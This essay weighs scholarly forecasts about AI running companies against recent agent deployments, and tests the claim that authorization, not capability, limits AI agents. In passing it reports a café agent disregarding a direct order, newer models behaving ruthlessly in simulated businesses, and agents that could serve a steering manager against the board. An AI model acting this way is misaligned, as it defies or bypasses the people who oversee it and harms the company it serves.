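In *Corporate Management in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Petrin argued that AI could take over the management of companies, and sooner than people might think. Petrin divided managers' work into administrative tasks, such as scheduling and reporting, and work that needs judgment. Scholars mostly agreed that AI would take over the administrative tasks but disagreed about the work that needs judgment. Petrin found it easier to imagine machines that beat people at everything than to believe that people would always be better at something, and cited experts who expected highly advanced machine intelligence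 within 20 to 30 years.

Technical progress has so far favored Petrin's side of that dispute. In November 2026, One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* described asking Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and need no more than 20 minutes of its owner's time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers about planned parks and water projects. It then read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. This work involved research, judgment and some creativity, but a business plan doesn't show that customers will pay.

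Petrin's division of work has held up less well. The San Francisco shop's agent could hire staff but got their schedule wrong, although Petrin had given scheduling as an example of administrative work. Petrin also expected "fused boards", in which one program would replace the members of a board and eventually the managers below them. No major company is known to have done this, and in places such as Delaware an AI system still cannot be a director. The forecast was for the long term, so the absence of fused boards after seven years is weak evidence against it.

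Petrin thought AI managers could improve companies' behavior because developers could program them to obey every applicable law. Modern agents are harder to control because their developers train them instead of writing out every rule. They can disregard even a direct order, as the Stockholm café's agent did.

Armour and Eidenmüller expected full automation to begin with subsidiaries that did one narrow job. They suggested companies that held a pool of loans, or a taxi business in which each driverless car belonged to its own company and an algorithm handled orders and billing. The parent would gain productivity and contain its liability. They saw legal openings in the Cayman Islands, where the law did not require a human director, and in Delaware, where on one reading of the law a company's charter could eliminate the board and so avoid the rule that directors must be human.

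They were right that businesses would hand over narrow functions first, such as Klarna's customer service and Ramp's coding of bills. But these agents work inside ordinary companies, which seem to have had little need for a separate legal entity. Similarly, driverless taxis now carry paying passengers, and their operators run them as fleets instead of setting up a company for each car. Subsidiaries may become more attractive if the losses from agents' mistakes grow, because their main advantage is limiting who has to pay.

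The best-known businesses run by agents are a shop and a café, where the work is about as varied as it can be in a small business. Armour and Eidenmüller assumed that AI would be excellent at a few tasks and useless at the rest, as most AI was in 2020. Language models instead became passable at a very wide range of tasks before they became dependable at most of them. Armour and Eidenmüller also expected algorithms to pursue their goals rigidly, and worried about a machine that ran a nuclear power plant to raise the company's share price. Early agents in real shops had nearly the opposite fault, since customers and employees could talk them out of their goals. But some newer models have behaved ruthlessly in simulated businesses, so the worry may yet prove justified.

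Enriques and Zetzsche argued against the idea that technology would solve the problems of corporate governance and make boards unnecessary. They called this idea the "tech nirvana fallacy" because it compares a supposedly perfect machine with fallible people. One of their technical objections was that AI learned from past data, which seldom show whether to enter a new market or dismiss a chief executive. They noted that developers had trained many compliance tools on emails from Enron, whose fraud made it a poor model for other companies. They also thought that an algorithm limited to yes-or-no rules could not handle cases that require discretion.

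Those technical objections have weakened. Current models are trained on far more than one company's emails, and they can judge cases that no rule covers, though sometimes badly. Enriques and Zetzsche partly anticipated this. They expected the problem of biased data to ease but the need for judgment to remain.

Their other argument has held up better because it doesn't depend on how good the technology is. Managers and shareholders can have conflicting interests, and an algorithm will tend to serve whoever selects and controls it. If executives choose the system that reports to the board, they can decide what it leaves out, and directors may question a machine's report less than an executive's. The dismissal at the San Francisco shop is a small example, if a manager did steer the agent toward it, and a more capable agent might serve such a manager even better.

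### Whether authorization is the bottleneck

In May 2026 the World Economic Forum stated that "authorization, not capability, is now the critical bottleneck" for AI agents. Its guide reports that companies can usually describe what an agent can do but struggle to define what it is allowed to do in a particular job. The Forum based the claim on practitioners' accounts, not measurements.

One way to test the claim is to ask whether an agent would do a task well if a company gave it full authority for that task tomorrow. If it would, the missing authority is the bottleneck.

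| Task | Likely result of full authority | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and summarizing records the user may see | Mostly good work | Authorization |
| Posting small invoices that match their orders | Mostly correct entries, which software can check | Authorization |
| Settling routine refunds under a fixed policy | Good results on common cases | Authorization, plus evidence of consistency |
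| Paying a mixed pile of bills | Too many duplicate or wrong payments | Reliability |
| Changing bank details on a supplier's request | Occasional large losses to fraud | Manipulation |
| Running a shop | Poor choices about stock and staff | Reliability |
| Signing through BankID | No lawful signature | Law and outside identity rules |

The claim is strongest for frequent, reversible work that leaves a record. When a small invoice from a familiar supplier matches its order, many companies could probably drop the approval step that Microsoft's Payables Agent requires, especially if software checked the match.

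Missing authority can't explain why agents fall short on long or open-ended work. Epoch had authorized the models that Hong tested to do its work, but none of them met its standard for an employee. The café's food counter was empty even though Andon Labs had let the agent order anything.

Low adoption does not settle whether the remaining limits will weaken. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, cited by Business Standard, found that 88% of organizations used AI in 2025, but the share using agents was below 10% in nearly every business function. Companies may have been unable to decide what to authorize, or they may have tried agents and found them unreliable or expensive.

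Authorization and capability are also less separate than the claim implies. A sensible company withholds authority because it doubts the agent's work, and it often lacks the evidence that the Forum's promotion gates require. To be 95% confident that an agent gets fewer than one invoice in 1,000 wrong, the company would need to see it process about 3,000 in a row correctly. At 200 invoices a month, that would take 15 months, and by then the AI provider may have replaced the model.
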